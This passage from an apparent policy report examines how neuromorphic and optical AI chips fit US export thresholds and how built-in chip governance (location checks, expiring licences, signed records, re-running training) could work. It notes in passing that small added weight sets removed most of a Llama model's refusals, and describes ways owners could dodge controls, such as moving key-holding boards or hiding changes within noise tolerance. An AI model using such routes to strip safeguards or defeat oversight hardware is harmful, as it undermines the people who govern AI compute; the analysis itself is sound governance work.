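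The chips also differed in numerical precision. NorthPole used 4-bit weights and mostly 4-bit inputs, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights with 16-bit inputs because IBM knew of no GPU software for the lower precision. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's lead mainly to its fast memory, which is plausible, but the test cannot separate the effect of memory from that of precision. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs have 4-bit arithmetic built in, so repeating the test with them would probably show a smaller gap. NorthPole's result is still impressive because IBM made the chip on a 12-nanometre process, which is less advanced than the 4- to 7-nanometre processes used for the GPUs.

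IBM has since built a full rack, described in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025). It holds 288 cards in 18 air-cooled servers, enough for three copies of a model with 8 billion weights. Each copy uses 84 cards and serves 28 users at about 360 tokens a second each. One copy drew 10 kilowatts including its servers, or 119 watts per card, compared with 42 watts for the card alone in the earlier test. Memory is the main constraint. Doubling the length of conversations to about 4,000 tokens halved the number of users each copy could serve. The researchers also needed GPUs to adapt the model to low precision, which took up to two weeks on eight H100s.

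### NorthPole and the export limits

DeBole and colleagues give the rack's peak as 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density follow from that figure and the chip's area of 795 square millimetres:

Speed per chip = 60,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 208 trillion operations a second

TPP = 208.3 × 8 ≈ 1,667

Performance density = 1,667 ÷ 795 ≈ 2.1

The Bureau of Industry and Security names "neural processors" in its definition of a controlled chip, but they are controlled only if they meet its thresholds. NorthPole falls outside the AI chip limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is just above the lowest threshold, 1,600, but that threshold applies only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2, and NorthPole's is lower. The next TPP threshold is 2,400. NorthPole's small 16-bit units could add about 420 to its TPP if each one does a multiply-accumulate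 every cycle, but the chip would still be below both 2,400 TPP and a density of 3.2.

NorthPole has 22 billion transistors, so it would also pass the transistor check that factories use. A rack of these uncontrolled chips matches the peak speed of about 30 H100s. As with the clusters of the 1990s, a buyer could assemble considerable computing power from parts that need no license, although only for inference.

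### Three ways regulation might fail

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that AI laws assume a conventional computer running a finished model. They say neuromorphic systems break this assumption in three ways. Compute thresholds fail because event-driven chips do few countable operations. Weight inspection fails because the weights keep changing on the chip. Dataset records fail because the system keeps learning from its surroundings after its maker has documented the training data.

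Kashif and colleagues' main evidence against compute thresholds is NorthPole's energy efficiency. But thresholds count operations, and NorthPole performs roughly as many as a GPU would. Both chips ran the same design of model, with 3 billion weights, which takes about 6 billion operations per token. Kashif and colleagues estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 GPU, but NorthPole has no such events, so the estimate has no clear basis. NorthPole is not covered by the export limits simply because its peak speed is about a tenth of an H100's.

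Legal thresholds for models count training operations, and developers trained the models in this section on conventional chips, whose operations can be counted. A regulator that counted only the final stage of training could still miss most of them. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the main stage of converting Alibaba's Qwen model into SpikingBrain 2.0 took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba had already used about 9 × 10²³ to train the original model, some 2,000 times as many. The same problem would arise if the converted model ran on a GPU.

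The argument would hold for a large model trained on event-driven hardware. The number of operations in that training would depend on how the chip represents values. A chip that sends the value 200 as 200 separate spikes does 200 additions for each connection, while one that sends it as a single spike carrying that number does one multiplication. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the operations that a chip skips. They could require developers to report how many operations the same network would need on a chip that skipped nothing, but that figure would overstate the work done by a network designed to be mostly inactive.

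Not every neuromorphic chip changes its weights as it runs. NorthPole's owner loads the weights before use and they stay fixed, so an inspector could examine them like any others. Loihi chips can learn as they run, and Kashif and colleagues are right that a test of such a device applies only to the weights it had when tested. A thousand devices that start out identical could each end up with a slightly different model. But Loihi stores its weights digitally, so its maker could build in a way to save copies for inspection. Regulators have also begun to deal with software that changes after approval. Since 2024, makers of AI medical devices have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance under final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

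The claim about datasets has the least to do with hardware. A phone keyboard that learns from its owner's typing raises the same questions about consent and bias on an ordinary processor. Kashif and colleagues cite the NorthPole test as an example of continuous learning, but IBM trained that model on a trillion tokens of computer code, adapted it with another 8.5 billion and then stopped training it. Their concern has little bearing yet on frontier models, but it does apply to cars, medical implants and other devices that might learn during use, where neuromorphic chips are most likely to be useful.

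### Measuring energy or tasks instead

NeuroBench, a set of tests that university and industry laboratories proposed in 2023, lets researchers compare neuromorphic systems with each other and with ordinary chips. Before it, one group might report spikes per neuron and another joules per answer, each on a task that suited its own chip. NeuroBench sets common tasks and measures accuracy, response time, power and energy per answer. It evaluates the network and the chip separately, so that researchers don't credit one with gains that came from the other.

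Kashif and colleagues propose requiring makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per answer on a standard test. This would help buyers, but energy use would be a bad threshold for risk. In IBM's test, the same model design used from 0.024 joules per token on the NorthPole cards to about 7 on four H100s serving a single user, with no change in capability. A rule aimed at systems that use a lot of energy would exempt the most efficient ones.

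Energy per token is more useful for estimating capacity. By IBM's figures, a site that supplies one megawatt to its chips could produce about 42 million tokens a second from the 3-billion-weight model on NorthPole cards, or about 5 million on H100s serving 16 users each. An inspector who knew only the power supply could be wrong by a factor of nine.

For export rules, timing systems on a standard language model would work better than counting operations, as with analogue machines. Officials could divide each result by an H100's. Training would need a separate score, such as the time needed to train a reference model to a set quality. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, already measures this on ordinary accelerators. NorthPole would score well on the first test and zero on the second. NeuroBench's tasks, which include recognising gestures and handwritten digits, are too small for this purpose.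 Kashif and colleagues report that Loihi 2 uses thousands of times less energy than a GPU on handwritten digits, but a GPU is almost idle on a problem that small.

An exporter who wants a low task score could run the test with bad software. Peak speed does not have this weakness, because a manufacturer can calculate it from the design. The GPU results in the Loihi comparison show how much bad software can lower a score, even when nobody intends it. Officials would have to run the tests themselves or use the best result anyone had achieved.

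For devices that learn, Kashif and colleagues suggest reporting a weight-change ratio, the number of weights changed in a period divided by the total. If a device with a million weights changed 2,000 of them in an hour, its ratio would be 0.2 per cent. A sudden jump could reveal tampering or rapid learning. But the ratio doesn't measure how much each weight changed or what the change did. Adding small sets of weights removed most of a Llama model's refusals, so a low ratio would not prove that a device was still safe. Inspectors would also need to retest its behaviour.

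Regulators can judge models by what they do, regardless of the hardware they run on. The EU's AI Act already allows this to some extent, since the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria that include test results and number of users.

### Suppliers and detection

Neuromorphic chips do not need the newest factories. Intel makes Loihi 2 on one of its advanced processes, but GlobalFoundries makes NorthPole at 12 nanometres and SpiNNaker 2 at 22. None of the three uses high-bandwidth memory. If such chips became useful for frontier AI, China could make them in its existing factories, although it would need a great many chips. DeBole and colleagues calculate that an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights would take 440 NorthPole cards. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would take about 3,700 cards and,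 at the rack's measured rate, roughly 400 kilowatts. A building drawing that much power would be less noticeable than a large training cluster.

These chips are easy to withhold for now because laboratories make them in small numbers and Intel offers Loihi 2 mainly to research partners. The older American control on "neural computers" might also cover a learning chip that the TPP thresholds missed, but it would not cover NorthPole.

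## Optical processors

Data centres already depend on optical links to carry data between chips. Optical processors, which do some of their arithmetic with light, are at a much earlier stage. One of the most advanced so far ran ordinary neural networks accurately, but at less than a tenth of an H100's speed. The American start-up Neurophos plans a chip that would be hundreds of times as fast as an H100 at low precision, but volume production is not due before 2028.

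### Moving data with light

Copper wires lose more of a signal as the distance and the data rate rise, so data centres usually use optical fibre for links longer than a few metres. A transceiver at each end converts electrical signals into light or back. In IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI*, the researcher Jean Benoît Héroux puts the energy use at 5 to 10 picojoules per bit and hopes to get it below one. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. Sending all of that by light would take 36 to 72 watts today, or about 7 watts at one picojoule per bit.

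To save this energy, engineers are moving the optical parts from the edge of the server to the processor's package. The American company Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware for optical links in 2025, according to its *Building What Comes Next*. The company's manufacturing partners are GlobalFoundries and the packaging company Amkor.

An optical link does no arithmetic, so it adds nothing to a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its separate test of connection speed in 2023. Better links can still weaken export controls by making it easier to combine many slower chips. Huawei already uses optical links to join the 384 chips in a super-node. The United States could not easily withhold the technology, since Chinese companies such as InnoLight are among the largest makers of transceivers.

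### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical multiplier is a lamp behind a tinted window. The lamp's brightness is the input, the fraction of light the window lets through is the weight, and the light that comes out is the product. A detector that collects light from several windows adds the products.

The layer from the earlier examples has inputs of 5, 2 and 1. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3 for the first output and 0, 4 and 1 for the second. A window can pass only a fraction of the light, from 0 to 1, so the weights must be divided by 4, the largest weight. The negative weight goes on a second panel of windows with its own detectors.

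| Lamp | Brightness | Light at first detector | Light at second detector | Light at first detector, negative panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

Electronics subtract the negative total from the first output, which leaves 2.75, and multiply both outputs by 4 to get 11 and 9.

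On a chip, designers often use an interferometer as the window. It splits a beam into two paths, delays one of them slightly and joins them again. If the two waves line up, all the light comes through, and if they are exactly opposed, they cancel. For a delay of φ, measured as an angle, the fraction that comes through is:

fraction = cos²(φ ÷ 2)

In an interferometer, a delay of 90 degrees gives a weight of 0.5, and 120 degrees gives 0.25. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* that interferometers work over a wide range of colours and tolerate heat well, but are large and need power to hold their settings. The main alternative is the microring, a tiny loop that responds to one colour. Microrings take up much less room, and together they can process many colours at once, each carrying a different input,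 but small temperature changes put them out of tune.

### Microsoft's analogue optical computer

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that works much like the lamps and windows. It has 16 tiny LEDs, two liquid-crystal panels for positive and negative weights, and a row of 16 detectors behind each panel, which is enough for 256 weights. Analogue electronics process the detectors' signals and send them back to the LEDs, and the loop repeats every 20 nanoseconds until the signals settle.

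The machine converts the result to digital form only at the end, which saves energy. The loop also resists noise, because each round pulls the signals back towards the same final state. But this works only for equilibrium models, which are networks whose answer is the state they settle into. Leading language models are not equilibrium models.

The researchers trained the networks on digital computers, then used the machine to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. It classified 99.8 per cent of the images the same way as a digital simulation of itself. The researchers reached 4,096 weights by running 16 blocks of 256 weights one after another.

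Most of the arithmetic was still digital. An ordinary computer first reduced each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, which took 12,544 multiply-accumulates in the smaller version. The optical part needed about nine rounds of 256 multiply-accumulates, or 2,304 in total.

Larger uses have only been simulated. Francesca Parmigiani, one of the researchers, told IBM that the simulation can model language models with a billion weights. The paper projects 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, over 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs. This projection assumes modules about 4 centimetres across that hold 4 million weights each, with 25 modules drawing 800 watts. At that rate, the 35-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would need 8,750 modules and 280 kilowatts.

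### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's 2025 processor is better evidence that light can run ordinary networks. It has four optical cores, each with a grid of 128 by 128 weights, stacked with digital control chips. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran the image recogniser ResNet, the 2018 language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one image test it kept 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining.

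Lightmatter got this accuracy from imprecise parts in two ways. It divided the numbers into blocks and scaled each block by its largest value, so that even a block of very small numbers used the full range of brightness. It also amplified the results before converting them to digital form. Most sums of 128 products are much smaller than the largest possible sum, so without amplification they would use only a few of the converter's levels. Amplifying them eightfold recovers three bits of precision, although the occasional large sum then exceeds the converter's range.

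Lightmatter's processor is not especially fast or efficient. It does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at its peak. Its four grids have 65,536 weights in total, the same as the number of multiply-accumulate units in the first TPU. The stated speed implies that each grid produces results 0.5 or 1 billion times a second, depending on how Lightmatter counts operations. The first TPU, built a decade earlier, did so 0.7 billion times a second. Light crosses the chip almost instantly, but the surrounding electronics limit how often the grids can produce results.

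Lightmatter's priorities have since changed. In its article, the company calls optical computing a look ahead at "what may come tomorrow" and says it is now fully committed to connecting chips.

At the same time, the Singapore team of another company, Lightelligence, described a processor called PACE. Its grid of 64 by 64 weights completes a multiplication in 3 nanoseconds. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE is 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems on one type of optimisation problem. PACE's short delay suits such problems because they need many short steps in a row, but language models need far more weights than it can hold.

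### Size, conversion, precision and memory

Optical parts are large because a device has to be longer than the wavelength of light to control light well. Each of Lightmatter's cores covers 349 square millimetres, or about 0.021 square millimetres per weight. The first TPU was roughly 17 times as dense, fitting its 65,536 units into at most about 80 square millimetres, even though it used a 28-nanometre process that was already old.

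Small grids do few multiplications per conversion, as small analogue memory arrays do. A grid with *n* rows and *n* columns does *n*² multiplications for every 2*n* conversions, or *n*/2 per conversion. That ratio is 32 for PACE and 64 for Lightmatter's cores, and it would be 500 for the grid that Neurophos plans. But in larger grids, light fades as it passes through more components, and small errors add up.

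The random arrival of photons limits precision. A detector that receives *N* photons on average typically counts about √*N* too many or too few. Keeping that error to one part in 256, which is 8-bit precision, takes 65,536 photons, which carry about 0.008 picojoules at the infrared wavelengths common in telecoms. Precision of 12 bits takes 256 times as much light, or about 2 picojoules. At 8 bits or fewer, the light therefore takes little energy, and the converters use most of the total. This is why AI's move towards 4-bit numbers helps optical designers.

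Optical processors also have difficulty with nonlinear operations and memory. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so the nonlinear steps between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, usually need electronics. Light is also hard to store, so the weights have to come from electronic memory, and a faster multiplier does not shorten the time it takes to read them. *LightCode* (2025) simulated language models on a system that combined optical and electronic processors, and found large energy savings but no gain in response time, for which a conventional GPU was still the best choice.

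### ACCEL and LightGen

Two Chinese chips have much higher headline speeds. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti et al., 2023) describes ACCEL, a chip built at Tsinghua University that processes light directly from a scene. The light passes through glass plates etched with tiny steps, which bend it so that each detector in a 32-by-32 grid receives a weighted mixture of the whole image. The detectors feed a small analogue circuit, which classifies the image.

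ACCEL classified pictures of horses, ambulances and wardrobes with 82 per cent accuracy, taking 72 nanoseconds per picture. Nvidia's A100 was equally accurate but took 0.26 milliseconds, over 3,000 times as long. However, the A100 was processing one small picture at a time, which leaves a GPU almost idle. The researchers etched most of ACCEL's weights into glass plates, so its owner can change only the small electronic part without replacing the plates.

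The paper gives ACCEL's speed as 4,550 trillion operations a second, counting everything the light does as it spreads through the plates. It also gives a more conservative figure of 301 trillion, based on how much work a conventional network would need for the same accuracy. If officials treated all these operations as 8-bit, ACCEL would have a TPP of 36,400 by the first figure, slightly more than Nvidia's B200, and about 2,400 by the second. Neither TPP is very informative about a chip that sorts pictures into three groups.

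LightGen, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities, generates images instead of classifying them. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how it fits millions of optical neurons on one chip and avoids converting the data between stages. According to Zhang, in *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster*, the team reports that LightGen is more than 100 times as fast and as energy-efficient as Nvidia hardware for images and video. A language model would need billions of weights, and an all-optical chip has no convenient way to store them.

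### Q.ANT

The German company Q.ANT has gone furthest in putting optical processors into working data centres. Its chips guide light through thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change quickly when a voltage is applied. The chips plug into ordinary servers next to CPUs and GPUs.

In March 2026 Q.ANT installed its second-generation optical processor at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports that the processor multiplies matrices more than 50 times as fast as the first generation and uses a sixth of the energy on typical tasks. Neither figure is a comparison with GPUs. In June the company ran an image generator and a model that predicts time series. Q.ANT (2026) gives a target of 30 times the energy efficiency of ordinary processors, but this covers only the optical circuit, not the rest of the server.

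In November 2026 Q.ANT ran part of a language model on an optical chip and the rest on an AMD GPU. The optical chip performed a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text of 16,000 tokens needs 256 million comparisons. A Fourier transform also mixes information from all the tokens but takes only about 224,000 steps, so some researchers use it to replace part of attention. The demonstration shows that the combination works, but Q.ANT published no comparison of speed or energy use, as iXBT points out. A GPU can also do Fourier transforms quickly.

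Q.ANT is also testing its chips at the cloud company IONOS, where more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for them. *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) reports that, in simulations, using the chips with CPUs and GPUs cut energy use by a factor of four to five. Q.ANT's founder, Michael Förtsch, stressed that the company has not yet achieved this on real hardware. Q.ANT plans to sell complete systems from the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews.

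### Neurophos's planned chip

Neurophos says it has solved the size problem. Its founder, Patrick Bowen, says a standard optical modulator is about 2 millimetres long and the company's own are 10,000 times smaller (Jacobs, *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*). The company's modulators form a surface that adjusts how much light it reflects. Its first product, the Tulkas T100, would have a grid of about 1,000 by 1,000 weights running at 56 billion cycles a second. Neurophos claims the chip would perform 470 petaflops (470,000 trillion operations a second) at 4-bit precision, using 1 to 2 kilowatts.

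The company has given other figures too. TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU that could herald the era* reported 234 petaops, with a 1,000-petaflop model to follow. The grid's dimensions help to explain the difference. If it is 1,024 by 1,024, a common size in computing, its peak is:

2 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 56 billion = 117 petaops

Two grids would give about 235 petaops, and four would give 470. Jacobs describes one grid per die and a package made from two large pieces of silicon, which fits the 235 figure. Neurophos would have to add grids or count operations differently to reach 470.

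| Claimed speed | TPP, if all operations are 4-bit | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 234 petaops | 936,000 | 195 |
| 470 petaops | 1,880,000 | 392 |
| 1,000 petaops | 4,000,000 | 833 |

These scores apply only if the American rule covers optical arithmetic, and its wording is unclear on this. If the optical grid counts, six T100s would nearly use up the 12 million TPP that a foreign data centre may offer Chinese companies without a licence. If it doesn't, only the chip's digital circuits count, and the older entry on "optical computers" might not cover it either.

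TPP would also overstate the chip's usefulness. *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* reports that the T100 is planned to have 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivering 20 terabytes a second. At one byte per weight, it could therefore read the 35-billion-weight model about 570 times a second, compared with 137 times for Nvidia's H200. When generating text for one user, a T100 would be worth about four H200s, although its TPP is 119 times as high.

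To reach its peak speed, the chip would have to apply each 4-bit weight it fetched to almost 6,000 tokens. That is possible when it processes long prompts, and Neurophos expects early customers to use it for this stage, alongside GPUs that generate the answers. But the grid would finish 6,000 tokens in about 0.1 microseconds and then need a million new weights. The chip's real speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly its surface can change. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* notes that the company has withheld details of the surface.

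All these figures are projections. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips are still in testing and that volume production is not expected before 2028. A trial at a Norwegian data centre is due in 2027.

### Training with light

Training requires frequent weight updates, which are less of a physical problem for optical chips than for resistor grids because many modulators can change their setting billions of times a second without wearing out. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports training a small network on the optical chip itself to sort images of 112 by 112 pixels, at up to 60 billion weight updates a second. The chip does 120 billion operations a second, about an eight-thousandth of an H100's 16-bit speed.

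Scaling optical training to large models is the harder problem. The small corrections made to a model's weights during training need more precision than most optical circuits offer. An optical system for training would therefore have to keep the weights and corrections in digital memory and use light only for the multiplications. It would need at least as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a GPU cluster training the same model.

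### Old factories, new materials

Optical chips can come from factories that make nothing else of use for leading AI:

| Chip | Manufacturing process | Electronics it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 180 nm, at China's SMIC | A small analogue circuit with SRAM |
| Q.ANT | 90 nm | CPUs and GPUs in the same server |
| PACE | 28 nm for the control chip | Control chip and converters |
| Lightmatter | 12 nm for the control chips | 50 billion transistors in the package |
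| Neurophos T100 | Possibly Intel or TSMC | SRAM, digital units and 768 GB of HBM |

The chips made on the oldest processes do the least on their own. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors, nearly as many as Taalas's entirely digital HC1. Counting operations the usual way, its TPP is only about 1,050, below every threshold, but it would still come under the presumption for chip factories because it exceeds the limit of 30 billion transistors. The T100 would need almost ten times as much HBM as an H100. A country that cannot buy GPUs because of controls on advanced factories and memory would face the same obstacles in building a T100.

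Optical processors would add some points of control, and Western governments do not hold all of them. Silicon emits light very poorly, so most chip-sized lasers use indium phosphide or gallium arsenide, as Han and colleagues explain. China refines nearly all the world's gallium and has required export licences for it since 2023 and for indium phosphide since 2025. Q.ANT runs its own pilot line for lithium niobate chips in Stuttgart, but a leading supplier of the coated wafers, NanoLN, is Chinese. Förtsch says that Q.ANT could take an order for 100,000 processors but is not sure its suppliers could keep up.

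Fast converters are a more promising target for US export controls. The US control list already covers analogue-to-digital converters with a resolution of 8 bits or more that take over 1.3 billion samples a second. A grid running at 56 billion cycles a second needs far faster converters, but they would fall outside that entry if their resolution were only 4 bits. Advanced packaging is another target, because optical and digital chips have to sit within micrometres of each other and stay aligned.

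If Neurophos met its targets, detection would become harder. The company envisions racks of 256 chips, each rack with the TPP of about 30,000 H200s. A rack would draw at most about half a megawatt, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply, while the H200s would draw roughly 21 megawatts. For now, slow memory would keep such a rack from doing the work of 30,000 H200s, except when processing prompts.

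## Governance mechanisms built into chips

Export rules apply when a company ships a chip. After that, officials usually cannot tell whether the buyer has moved it or what it is computing. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that confirm their own location, stop working without a licence or keep a signed record of what they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms, some inside chips and some outside, as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work. Ansari notes that the taxonomy does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. Most of the mechanisms could still work on such hardware because they depend on the digital circuits around the arithmetic. The exceptions are those that count operations or repeat a calculation.

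### Location checks

For a location check, each chip needs a secret key that no other chip has. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

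If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Beijing or from a nearby chip on a slow connection. Delays only make a chip look further away, so an owner cannot fake a nearby location without extracting the chip's key. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

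This check works regardless of how the chip computes, but it locates the key, not the arithmetic units. In an H100, the two are on the same piece of silicon. An optical machine might have its key on a separate control board, which the owner could leave in Malaysia while using the optical part in China with a new board. To prevent this, the maker would have to put the key in the same package as the hardest part to replace.

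Companies already track some of their chips. Alphabet reportedly locates its own TPUs to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses a program that customers install on their servers to estimate where GPUs are from their operating data and network delays, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States.

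Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1 per cent of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had supplied by late 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool runs on chips of the H100's generation, but can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine only on the two later generations. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

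### Licences that expire

The most detailed design for an off-switch, by the researcher James Petrie, puts thousands of small security blocks on a chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs to work. To renew its licence, a block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Each licence adds to an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the circuitry it controls.

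Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari lists off-switches among the mechanisms that need research. In a simpler proposal, a GPU whose licence had expired would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel has sold processors with a comparable feature that unlocks extra functions for customers who pay.

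A licence for 10²¹ operations would let an H100 run at its peak 16-bit speed for about 12 days. There is no settled way to count operations on an analogue or spiking chip, so its licence would have to limit running time instead. The off-switch could disable the converters or the digital control chip. It should not disable only an external laser, because an owner could replace the laser.

A government with a specialised laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire its security blocks, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips. Ansari sees a more serious threat in hidden weaknesses added during design or manufacture, and argues that security features should at least leave evidence of tampering. Such features would not help much with chips that a rival country designs and makes itself. Many governments would also refuse to depend on chips that the United States could switch off. Petrie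 and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Signed records of what a chip ran

Nvidia burns a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, carries Nvidia's signature. It can then sign a report of its configuration, which shows an outsider that a genuine chip started with approved firmware. Cloud customers use this feature to protect their data. A regulator would also want to know which model the chip trained and how much computing that took.

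The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a trustworthy record. A stronger proposal adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. A maker could put the same processor beside an optical or analogue chip. It would detect which weights the owner loaded and which answers came out, but it could not count operations inside the chip or track changes that a neuromorphic chip makes to its own weights.

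Ansari says signed records of whole workloads need research. The H100's protection did not cover jobs spread across several GPUs. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin systems protect a rack of 72 GPUs, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model requires fast links between chips, so designers could restrict training by building chips that exchange data quickly only within an authorised group. One proposal would limit traffic with chips outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second. Ansari rates such limits as speculative when built into chips and near-term when applied to the network outside them.

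Training methods that need little communication weaken this limit. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-weight model trained over the internet, a training step takes 23 seconds, and each machine sends 20 gigabytes and receives 20 gigabytes per exchange. At 1 gigabyte a second, an exchange takes 40 seconds. The machines would spend 37 per cent of their time computing if they synchronised after every step, and 98 per cent if they synchronised every hundred steps.

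The effect also depends on the size of the chip. Most traffic in a Cerebras machine stays on one wafer and never reaches an external link. A Groq system needs links between dozens of chips, so a tight limit could slow its ordinary inference while barely affecting Cerebras.

### What each mechanism assumes

The next table lists what each mechanism needs from the hardware, including the re-running of training described below.

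| Mechanism | Readiness | Secure digital controller | Unique key | Programmable firmware | Countable operations | Repeatable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Near-term, in software | Yes | Yes | Yes, to add it after sale | No | No |
| Expiring licence | Needs research | Yes | Yes, to identify the chip | No | Only if it limits operations | No |
| Signed record | Needs research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it includes a total | No |
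| Link limit on the chip | Speculative | Yes | Yes | Helpful | No | No |
| Re-running training | Needs research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A secure controller and a cryptographic key, both found in bank cards, take little space and do not need the newest transistors. Most analogue, optical and neuromorphic machines already contain digital control circuits, so whether a maker adds these two parts depends mainly on whether it has a reason to.

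### Checking training by running it again

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what a developer had trained. As Ansari describes it, firmware on the chips regularly saves the model's weights and computes a hash of them, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the weights changes. The developer stores the hashes where inspectors can trust them. Later the inspectors pick some chips, ask for their records and repeat parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. If a repeated part ends with the same weights, the record is probably accurate.

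Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose a developer divides it into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them. If inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random, they use 3 per cent of the original computing and have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every false one.

Even digital chips do not always give repeatable results, because they round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01. Different GPU models split long sums differently, and even the same GPU may change the order from run to run. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

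In 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab measured the problem for inference by giving a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should always produce the same answer. It got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the order of additions depended on how many requests the server was handling together. After the company's engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Getting identical results from different types of GPU is harder. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh did this for training on three types by recording how one had rounded borderline numbers, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

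Digital differences are therefore an engineering problem, though solving it reduces speed and takes up storage. Groq's chips should have less of this problem, because their software fixes the order of every step in advance. Analogue noise is physical, so inspectors could not expect an exact match and would have to accept any result within a tolerance, which might have to be large. In the flash-memory cluster that ran Llama 3, noise changed each weight by about 15 per cent on average, while rounding to the 16-bit format common in training changes a number by at most 0.4 per cent.

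A dishonest developer could hide changes within that tolerance. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, accepted approximate matches, and in 2022 researchers forged convincing records for it with much less computing than real training takes. Inspectors could reduce random noise by averaging, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 repetitions. Averaging would not remove the fixed errors of a particular chip, so inspectors might also need access to the original machine. For analogue training, they would probably learn more from testing the finished model than from repeating the run.

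### Moving the checks to the host or the building

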